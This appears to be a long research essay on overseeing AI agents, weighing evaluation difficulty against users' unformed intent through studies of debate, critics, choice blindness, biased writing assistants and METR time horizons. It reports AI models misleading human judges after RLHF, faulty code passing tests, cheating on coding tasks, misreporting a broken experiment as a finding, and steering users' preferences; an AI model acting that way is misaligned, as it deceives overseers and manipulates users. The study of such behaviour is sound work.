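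Individual failures are more useful here than the averages. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set too low a limit on how much text they could use. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This violates a clear standard, because everyone agrees that the effects of a faulty set-up should not be reported as a result. The error would also be easy to miss, because the finding would look plausible in the finished report, and a reader would have to open the individual runs to learn that the models had been cut off.

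A chart from the same round failed in nearly the opposite way. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much information in its graph. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. It would be hard to write rules that separate the two, since the right amount of detail depends on the data and the point of the chart. But the fault is obvious after a few seconds of looking at both charts.

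Judging the chart is a fuzzy task that people do well, like recognising a bus. The example is weak evidence about unformed intent either way, because Epoch already had a house style and had used it many times, but the model lacked a full description of it.

Hong's November study also reports that, on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the key findings. The requirement that a research idea be new is clear enough, though a judge has to know the field well to apply it. Picking out key findings comes closest to a problem of unformed intent, because which finding matters depends on what the researchers want their readers to learn, and they may not decide that until they see the results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes having a model mark its own work a less reliable way to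 save time.

Supplying a finished example makes judging easier. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, and its judges compare each result with a paid professional's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The professional's version shows the judge both what good work looks like and how a competent person understood the client's request, but a client who hires an AI to avoid paying a professional won't have that version.

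The choice of research question is harder to judge than the design of a study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Researchers broadly agree on what makes a good design for a given question. For instance, it should separate a policy's effects from those of everything else that changed at the same time. Researchers agree much less about which questions are worth answering. Of recent results, Hall and Myers's finding best supports the view that intent is the limit, although a scholar can have firm views on what is worth knowing long before she sees anyone's proposals.

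AI has become very good at finding errors when researchers agree on what counts as one. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) catalogued errors that occur in studies of government policy and measured how many of them AI systems could detect. Early reasoning models caught about 30%. By February 2026 the best models caught five errors in six, and in July one of them caught 99% in a test on cases with a single error. The lowest cost of catching half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

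This seriously challenges the claim that people won't be able to check AI research, since a researcher with such a tool doesn't need to find the errors herself. But the 99% applies to kinds of error that people had already catalogued. It doesn't measure how well the tools find kinds of mistake nobody has thought of, or dependencies between papers that are each correct. False alarms matter as much as catches, because a tool that flagged every sentence would catch every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms with an earlier model than the one that reached 99%.

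### People checking answers they could not have given

Asking questions that have one right answer is the cleanest way to remove the problem of intent. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues did this in *Confirmation bias* (2025), using two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language that few people can read. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

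In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's original answers, which were wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was originally wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had changed its answer during the conversation, and a few others were due to luck or slips. In 40 cases, about one in five of the 192, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining what it told them.

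Half of the participants also read an argument for each option before they started. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, though not significantly better overall.

The second study gave people far more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, showed them GPT-4's answers and explanations to 48 questions, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought at least one suggestion on the list would probably point a non-expert in the right direction. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. Overall, the participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

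After their research, they also became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this kind of result to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. A person who has just read a fluent explanation of why option A is right looks for facts about option A.

Everyone in this study knew what a correct translation or a correct point of law was for. In the terms of the secretary's website example, the chance s of having a settled intent was 1, and the chance e of judging correctly was about 0.74. A perfect inspector would therefore have added 26 points, while a perfect interviewer would have added nothing. This is about as direct as evidence for the evaluation view gets, but it comes from laypeople and older models. A surgeon would have done better on the surgery questions, and the claim that matters for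 the future is about work for which no expert is available.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the first sandwiching experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues' participants beat both the model and their own unaided scores. On the exam questions, participants who sent the model more than one message were significantly less likely to be right. That fits a strategy of answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest, which can beat both the model and unaided participants without anyone catching a mistake. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. It can't explain the improvement on questions about short stories, where people could search the text themselves.

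A broader review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found much the same limit. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding the people usually made the result worse.

Experts who can't answer a question may still know enough to rule something out. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's illness and yet be sure that it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI's accuracy from such judgements. For each question with K options, they choose one option at random and ask a specialist in that field whether it is the answer. Suppose the specialist says no. If the AI is right, it can't have picked that option. If it is wrong,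 it picked that option with probability 1/(K − 1). So if A is the AI's accuracy and q is how often it avoids the options that specialists rule out,

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, and we can calculate this without knowing the right answers. This method takes more labour, because at that accuracy it takes about 3.9 questions with one option ruled out to learn as much as from one question with a known answer.

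The method is clever, but it gives only an average, so a doctor can't use it to check whether a particular diagnosis is right. It also magnifies the specialists' mistakes, because with four options an error of two points in q becomes six points in A. And someone has to supply a list of options that includes the right one, which is easy for an exam but much harder for an open question such as what a new AI system might do.

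### Debates and critics

Debate is meant to help in this situation, since an opponent has a reason to point out what the judge would miss. Early results with human judges were good. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered questions about a story they could not read. They were right 84% of the time after two human experts debated the answer, and 74% after talking to a single "consultant", an expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

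In both experiments the debaters could quote from the story, so the judges had some solid evidence. Debaters arguing about whether a new AI system is safe may have no such text to quote.

The comparison with a consultant may also make debate look better than it is. If a consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes it will be too, so any method that makes her more suspicious looks good. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. But real overseers usually deal with a model that gives the answer it prefers and is right far more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues tested this setup in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker language models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but it helped judges when the stronger model was wrong. Recchia and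 colleagues saw the same pattern in people who read arguments for both options.

Evaluation that shows "no overall advantage" can still be useful, because overall accuracy treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as equally bad, and overseers seldom do. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 10 are wrong. Someone who accepts them all is right 99% of the time but catches no errors. Someone who catches five of the errors but also rejects 10 correct answers is right 98.5% of the time. The first person has probably made the better choice if a wrong answer means a broken website, but the second probably has if it means releasing a dangerous system.

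Critics have a clearer record than debaters, at least on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code and found that it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so people still improved the reviews even though the AI was better at finding bugs. A reported bug is often easy to confirm by running the code, whereas Recchia's participants had to decide whether to believe an explanation.

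### Wrong answers that training made more convincing

Companies train many AI models on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They trained one model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs, both on feedback that stood in for human approval. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer or program was correct.

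People approved of the models' work more often after the models were trained, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and by 18 points on the programs. The model trained on the questions had learned to defend wrong answers by inventing or selecting evidence and by making more consistent arguments. The model trained on programming wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the judges tried.

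This result is an experimental example of the third premise of the evaluation argument. Training removed errors that people notice and kept the ones they miss, although nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. The models were small by current standards, and the judges were in a hurry. Since then, developers have relied more on tests and AI judges than on a few minutes of human attention. But the newer models that cheated on impossible coding tasks had plenty of such training, and a test that a program can pass without doing its job can let errors through just as a hurried reader can. The experiment with programs suggests that whoever marks the final work should keep some checks out of training altogether. A model can learn to satisfy a check that has never affected its reward only by doing what the check measures or by learning something similar from the other checks.

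## Can people rely on an intent that an AI helped them form?

Checks that never affected an AI's training are useful only if the AI cannot change the standard behind them. Suppose the recipe club's agent is bad at building an ingredient search. It could improve the search, or it could keep showing the secretary layouts without one until she decides that browsing suits the club better. She would then have a settled intent and could correctly judge that the site met it. In the earlier formula, s and e would both be 1, so oversight would count as a success even though the agent had helped choose the standard for judging its own work.

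An agent can lead people to want simpler things without planning to. If developers train it to satisfy people, and people who want simpler things are easier to satisfy, training will favour behaviour that makes people want simpler things.

### Which self should the agent satisfy?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem formally. The usual mathematical model of an agent scores each action by one fixed rule. In this paper's model, the rule depends on the person's current state of mind, which the agent's actions can change. Someone then has to decide whether to use the person's scores from before or after the change.

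In an invented example, the agent runs the club's site for two months and picks one home page to use throughout. The card index doesn't change what the secretary cares about. A page that shows members' votes makes her care about popularity by the second month, and a daily contest makes her care about it a great deal. The table shows three ways of adding up her scores for the two months.

| Home page | Earlier self scores both months | Each self scores her own month | Later self scores both months |
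|---|---|---|---|
| Card index | 3 + 3 = **6** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Members' votes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 6 = **7** | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Daily contest | −5 − 5 = −10 | −5 + 8 = 3 | 8 + 8 = **16** |

An agent that serves her earlier self keeps the card index. An agent that serves each self in turn chooses the votes, and one that serves her later self runs the contest. Nobody has lied, and every score accurately reflects what she likes at the time. Learning more about her wouldn't help, because the agent already knows how she would react to each page. Carroll and colleagues also assume full knowledge of people's preferences and how they change, and still find no neat solution.

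We can't tell from a person's gains and losses alone whether a change in what they want is welcome. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Seeing the first one loses him 100 points, but he then gains 100 points from each one after that. From the third step onwards, a system that serves each self in turn scores higher overall by converting him. Siding with the earlier self is tempting in Bob's case, but the same numbers could describe a boy who hates reading until a teacher gets him through his first novel.

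A person's earlier wishes can also be a poor guide. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that kept following his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

They compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious rules allows the agent to act only if every self the person might become would score the result at least as high as the result of doing nothing. If doing nothing means leaving the card index in place, this rule forbids the votes, because the earlier self gives them 2 points and the card index 6.

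The table still makes the secretary's position look better than it is, because it includes a score from her earlier self for every page. If her intent is unformed, some of those scores don't exist yet, and she can't protect herself on those points by holding the agent to original wishes she didn't have.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Asking a person afterwards whether she stands by her decision, and why, may not be a reliable safeguard. In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly swap what a person chose for what she rejected, and she often fails to notice.

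Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with the kind of judgement that companies collect to train language models. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had picked it. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

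One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky "aside from the moon and the sun". The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

This doesn't mean that 91% of the choices had no real preference behind them. Wu also sorted the explanations by which answer they drew on. In 69 cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice while looking at the other answer, so their first judgement seems to have survived the swap. Another 71 explanations were too vague to classify. Nine people who had never objected later described the swaps in a questionnaire, so some people noticed and kept quiet. The swaps also didn't corrupt any recorded choices, because the wrong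 answer appeared only after each person had chosen. And people were judging strangers' conversations with a chatbot, whereas the secretary would be more likely to notice if she had picked a private archive and the agent thanked her for choosing a public site.

The remaining 42 cases, about one swap in five, are more worrying because people drew their reasons from an answer they had rejected moments before. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a person made the choice they are explaining. An agent that misreports a person's decision may also sometimes change it. Wu did not test whether these people came to prefer the swapped answer, but cites earlier experiments in which swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, and swapped political answers changed how people intended to vote.

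An AI witness might not be much better. Wu had fifteen language models choose between answers and then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But the models could usually reread their own reasons. When Wu let them give only the letter of their choice, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false reports to 52%. Direct pressure had a larger effect. When Wu reported the choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better, the median model among the thirteen with clean data gave up its choice 91% of the time.

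### Writing with an assistant that has an opinion

In choice blindness experiments, researchers interfere after people have chosen, but a writing assistant can influence people while they are still working out what they think. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early test in which people who wrote about social media with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

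*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which everyone wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from a language model instructed to favour testing, and could accept one by pressing a key. A third read the model's arguments as a list before writing.

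People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so learning new facts doesn't fully explain the shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked people for their opinions on topics such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before they wrote about them. The people with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while those without it did not. Telling people about the bias, either before or straight after they wrote, made no difference. Most people denied that the assistant had influenced them, and about three-quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social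 issues*.

People can report a different preference without wanting something different. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips of a vehicle in a game with fixed points for moves, coins and reaching the goal. Training people to judge in a particular way changed which clip they preferred, as did rewording the question in some settings, though the points stayed the same. Similarly, someone who has just written an essay in favour of testing may have those arguments in mind when she answers a survey, and forget them within a week. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only the short-term effect.

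*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how the assistant influences writers. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. A suggestion typically appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had finished thinking. Writers then spent their effort deciding whether they agreed with it, and elaborated on its ideas. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. Writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

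The assistants in these experiments were instructed to be biased, but *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote about political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Participants made changes only 23% of the time, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. Other people who read both versions judged the writers' views to be more extreme in the AI's version (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confidently held (by 7.8 points).

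The writers had said they did not want an AI to make them look more extreme. In a follow-up, the researchers added disclaimers about this tendency, but these had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. The study did not measure whether anyone's own opinion changed. About half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better, and a paragraph that someone struggled to write isn't necessarily the best guide to what they think. Still, people approved text that made them look more extreme despite having said they did not want this, so approval is a weak test of whether the text matches their intent.

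The secretary's intent for a website is probably also easier to influence than a political opinion. People have usually heard the arguments about the death penalty before, whereas she may be thinking about recipe layouts for the first time. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that making a choice changes later preferences most often when the person's initial preference was weak or uncertain.

### Safeguards against a persuasive assistant

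*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, proposes five limits on how an AI may change people. An assistant that is good at persuasion could satisfy several of them and still persuade the secretary to want a site without a search, if that would get the assistant better marks.

One test is whether the person endorses what happened when she looks back. The assistant can pass this test by changing her preferences, because a secretary who has come to prefer browsing will endorse a site for browsing. The last column of the table shows this case, in which the contest wins. Asking her again after a month away from the assistant would make the test harder to pass, but only if the influence fades, and the writing experiments were too short to show whether it does.

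Another is that a person's wants, goals, commitments and values should not conflict. If the secretary believes that everyone should be able to find recipes easily, a site without a search feature conflicts with that belief. The assistant could remove the conflict by adding a search feature or by weakening the belief.

A third limit forbids the AI from making people's factual beliefs less accurate. This rules out lying about what a search would cost, but the AI can still choose which true things to mention and in what order.

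Kanwal and Tran also want an AI to keep a person's options open while it is unsure what she wants. If search can easily be added to a site later, a bad decision to leave it out is easier to reverse, but a secretary who has been persuaded by the AI has no reason to reverse it.

The remaining proposal, a limit on the amount of influence, doesn't depend on the person's own opinion. It compares what she wants at time t, written θₜ, with what she would have wanted under some baseline:

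Δₜ = d(average θₜ with the assistant, average θₜ under the baseline)

Here d measures how far apart the two averages are. Kanwal and Tran would cap each Δₜ and their sum. In the first experiment with essays on testing, the baseline was the group that wrote alone, and the difference was almost half a point.

The paper leaves the choice of baseline open, suggesting that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. This choice matters a great deal for a person with an unformed intent, because any help will move her a long way from having no view. The formula can also miss an assistant's influence because it compares only average outcomes. Let 0 stand for a private site and 1 for a public one, and suppose the secretary, left alone, would stay undecided at 0.5. An assistant that talks her into 0 half the time and into 1 half the time leaves the average at 0.5,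 so Δₜ is zero, although the assistant makes up her mind for her every time. Comparing the full distribution of outcomes would detect this influence.

A cap on how much each person changes can also allow a large effect on a population. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the essay experiments, told Science News that changing an election result might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania.

The post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* defines a much stricter safeguard, in which facts that the AI cannot affect determine the goal it learns. This safeguard would work for the card index, but not when the secretary's intent depends on which drafts she sees.

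Varying which draft people see first can test whether they already have an intent, and it can also reveal an assistant's influence. Suppose 20 club members see a private archive first and another 20 see a public site first. If 14 of the first group end up wanting the archive but only 6 of the second do, the order determined the choice of about two in five members. The essay experiments used a similar method, assigning people at random to write with or without the assistant. Random comparison is the most convincing of these safeguards because it detected an influence in those experiments that most of the writers denied.

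One secretary cannot see both drafts first, so the comparison can show how easily the order sways people like her, but not whether it swayed her. An assistant that leads everyone to the same conclusion wherever they start would also pass, so the comparison should include people who use other assistants and people who use none. If these groups disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is right.

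A record of who contributed what would help against the simplest tricks. If the club keeps its own note of the secretary's decisions, the agent can't tell her that she chose something else. But a record of accepted suggestions would miss much of the influence, because people who accepted no suggestions also shifted. The logs Bhat and colleagues used are better because they also include suggestions people saw and ignored. Even those logs can't show what an assistant left out, such as the layout with a search.

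The easiest safeguard may be Naaman's habit of writing down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help. The secretary could do the same. She would have nothing to write where her intent is unformed, but the gaps would at least help her see later which of her wishes she formed only after she began working with the agent.

### Judging the influence and trusting the adviser

These difficulties suggest that co-constructing intent brings back the problem of evaluation. The secretary still has to judge the site, and someone also has to judge whether the agent helped her make up her mind or made it up for her. The experiments suggest that she is badly placed to make the second judgment herself.

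Evaluating an intent that an AI helped form is harder than most evaluation. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) asked people whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. When an AI disagreed with them, people changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. The researchers could tell that the AI was biased because they could compare its answers with a measure of the faces. Nobody has such a measure for whether a recipe club should want a search feature.

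The secretary may still have firm wishes about how the agent should influence her. She probably wants to see the serious alternatives, to hear about their drawbacks, and not to lose an option because the agent is bad at building it. She can want these things before she has any view about layouts, and an inspector can check the agent's conduct against them. Some of what looked like a lack of intent therefore becomes a question of evaluation, but not all of it, because people may also not have thought about which kinds of influence they accept.

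The alignment researcher Paul Christiano offers a more hopeful view in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018). He calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. This definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge, so an aligned assistant can misunderstand her. It would also try to learn her preferences in the way she wants, for example by weighing how much a decision matters to her, how sure it is of the answer and how annoying it would be to ask. By extension, if she wants help working out what she wants, such an assistant would help as a good architect does, without steering her towards whatever is easiest to build.

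People often rely on advisers who influence what they want, and few homeowners would say their house isn't really theirs because an architect changed their mind about the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. They point out that people generally manage to help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of which of a friend's selves to serve. The essay experiments are also weak evidence against Christiano's view, since an assistant secretly instructed to promote standardised testing is not trying to do what the writer wants.

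Röttger and colleagues' finding is harder to answer, because nobody told their assistants to exaggerate. Christiano could reply that this is a failure of skill, not motive. But the secretary needs both, and good intentions would not have prevented the exaggeration. In one follow-up, adding an instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Choosing the least distorting of several drafts cut the effect by about half, but people then preferred the AI's version 49% of the time instead of 59%, so a company competing for users would have little reason to make that change.

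Christiano's view also describes what a good assistant would do, but it doesn't include a way for the secretary to recognise one. So the first conclusion is stronger for oversight, even if he is right about what to build. People use reputation and second opinions to judge human advisers. The club could ask an agent from another company, but Röttger and colleagues found that the models from three companies distorted writers' views in the same direction on 18 of the 20 qualities that readers rated on a scale. A member who has worked out her own wishes without using any of these models would give the secretary a more independent second opinion.

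## Which difficulty grows as AI becomes more capable?

An agent that understood the secretary better would have less need for other members' opinions about what she wants. It could also take on bigger jobs for her, which raise questions she has never considered.

Better models help with intent partly because they infer unstated intent more accurately. They also produce drafts quickly, so people can try several before deciding what they want, which an architect's client can't do with houses. If an agent can build three working versions of the site in an afternoon, the secretary can try each one with real recipes before deciding whether strangers may read them.

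But a more capable agent also decides more without asking. An early chatbot might have written a single page of code, leaving the secretary to make many other decisions herself before she had a site. An agent that delivers the finished site makes those decisions for her. If she likes the result, she may next ask for a printed cookbook and a system for paid subscriptions, which she has probably thought about even less than she had about the website.

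Greater capability also makes evaluation easier in some ways and harder in others. AI systems already catch most of the catalogued errors in policy studies, and they find bugs that paid reviewers miss. But they also produce far more work for people to check, sometimes in forms that are harder to follow. Fourati and colleagues claim that people will have to take part in forming some standards at any level of AI capability, but that need could still grow or shrink as capability increases.

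### A hundred unasked choices

Suppose that each choice the agent makes without asking has a 95% chance of matching what the secretary wants, and that its errors are independent. The chance that every choice matches is then

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 for 20 choices

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 for 100 choices

An agent that gets all 20 choices right on about a third of small jobs will almost never get all 100 right on jobs five times as large, even if it matches the user's intent at the same rate on each choice. To succeed as often on the larger jobs, it would have to match her intent on about 99% of choices.

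The average number of mismatches is a fairer measure, however, because nobody expects a builder to match every wish. With n choices and a probability p of matching on each, that average is n(1 − p), which is one for the small job and five for the large one. The average grows if the number of choices rises faster than the error rate, 1 − p, falls.

Independence is also a doubtful assumption, since the agent makes all its choices after reading the same request. Suppose five broad questions, such as whether the site is for members or the public, each determine 20 of the 100 choices. If the agent independently answers each question correctly with probability 0.95, all 100 choices match with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The average number of mismatches is still five, but they now occur in groups of 20. If we don't know how the errors are related, we know only that the chance of a perfect match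 is between 0 and 95%.

Related errors do more damage, since together they can turn a members' archive into a public magazine. They are also easier to prevent, because asking who the site is for would settle 20 choices, while no single question would settle many of 100 unrelated ones.

Many of these choices are easy to reverse. If the agent puts the desserts above the soups in a menu, the secretary can swap them in a minute, so the order isn't worth a question. If it imports ten years of recipes without recording the season of each one, the club might need ten hours to repair the archive. A 5% chance of losing ten hours is an average loss of half an hour, so a two-minute question about seasons is well worth asking. Once the agent is right 99.9% of the time, the average loss from not asking falls to 36 seconds, and the agent should stop asking about seasons. It should still ask before it publishes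 members' addresses, because the club could never fully undo that.

The secretary can reverse a choice only if she notices it. If she is always logged in, a site that strangers can read looks the same to her as one they can't. Later choices may also depend on an earlier one, so a choice that was easy to change on the first day may be hard to change by the time she notices it.

A more basic limit is that the 95% applies only to choices on which she has an intent to match, so a better p doesn't help where her intent is unformed. On those choices, she might still accept whatever the agent chose because it was there when she first looked, and it would count as a success if we judged the agent by her complaints.

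### How fast the tasks are growing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

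A task length that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If the number of choices an agent makes without asking grew in proportion, an agent that gets 5% of them wrong would have to cut that rate to 0.5% within a year to keep the average number of mismatches per task the same. This estimate is rough, because people may not hand over the longest tasks a model can manage, and a task that takes ten times as long may not contain ten times as many choices that anyone cares about. METR doesn't measure the error rate on such choices, because its tasks have a standard of success before the model begins.

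METR's work has become harder as models improve. To measure how long a task takes a person, someone has to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The results are correspondingly imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

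The trend is more certain than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Equal multiples of time also may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

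METR knows what it wants to find out, but finding out takes more resources as the models improve. The difficulty is therefore in evaluation, even for an organisation that does little else. METR can at least choose tasks with answers that are easy to check, whereas the secretary needs a particular website, even if it is hard to check.

METR has also tried tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Yet Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from clearly below it for models a year earlier, so the bar must be lower than usefulness. METR's researchers could apparently recognise a useless design, but we don't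 know whether they could have said beforehand what a useful one would contain. We therefore can't tell whether the models lacked the skill or a clear account of what METR wanted.

AI may improve more slowly at work that is hard to check. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check many answers in those fields, which makes it easy to reward a model for correct ones during training. If progress is slower where answers can't be checked automatically, AI will be least able to help people check the work they most need help with.

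### What researchers delegate at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% for those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

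These two figures don't show that agents do well on clearly specified tasks and badly on vague ones, a pattern that would support the intent view. Code for serving a model has fairly clear requirements, such as giving the right output quickly and without crashing. The agents may do badly at it because the engineering is hard.

OpenAI's measure of success also tends to hide unformed intent. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded and excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a researcher asks for an analysis, reads it, and realises that she wanted to know something else, it is unclear whether the task succeeded, so it may well be excluded.

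The September report also states that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher might intervene because the agent made a mistake (evaluation), because she had forgotten to mention something (unstated intent), or because the first results changed what she wanted (unformed intent). OpenAI counts these together. If it asked researchers to give the reason for each of a few hundred interventions, it would have better evidence than now exists about which difficulty matters more, at least for AI research. Repeating this every few months would show which kind was growing.

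The overall number of interventions can't show which difficulty is growing. It might fall because agents have become better at inferring what researchers want, or because researchers have stopped reading the output closely enough to object.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from these data that benchmarks are a poor guide to how AI performs on real work. He uses a general index of AI capability to estimate the length of tasks that models should complete 80% of the time by METR's measure. His estimate is 33 times the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete at that rate in practice, and 41 times the equivalent figure from Google. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour clearly defined tasks over messy ones.

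Unstated intent could be part of that mess. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions, whereas a busy researcher may type two lines and assume that the agent knows the rest. But real work also involves unfamiliar systems, broken tools and some requests that nobody could fulfil. The 33-fold gap therefore shows that the benchmarks are missing something important, but not how much of it is intent. One could test this by having researchers write out a random half of their requests in full before the agents begin. If agents succeeded much more often on that half, unstated intent would explain a good part of the gap.

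### How developers divide the work of oversight

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee software agents. Twelve used agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers oversaw agents in at least four ways. They configured the agent before giving it a task (*a priori control*), planned the task with it (*co-planning*), watched it work (*real-time monitoring*), and examined what it had done (*post hoc review*).

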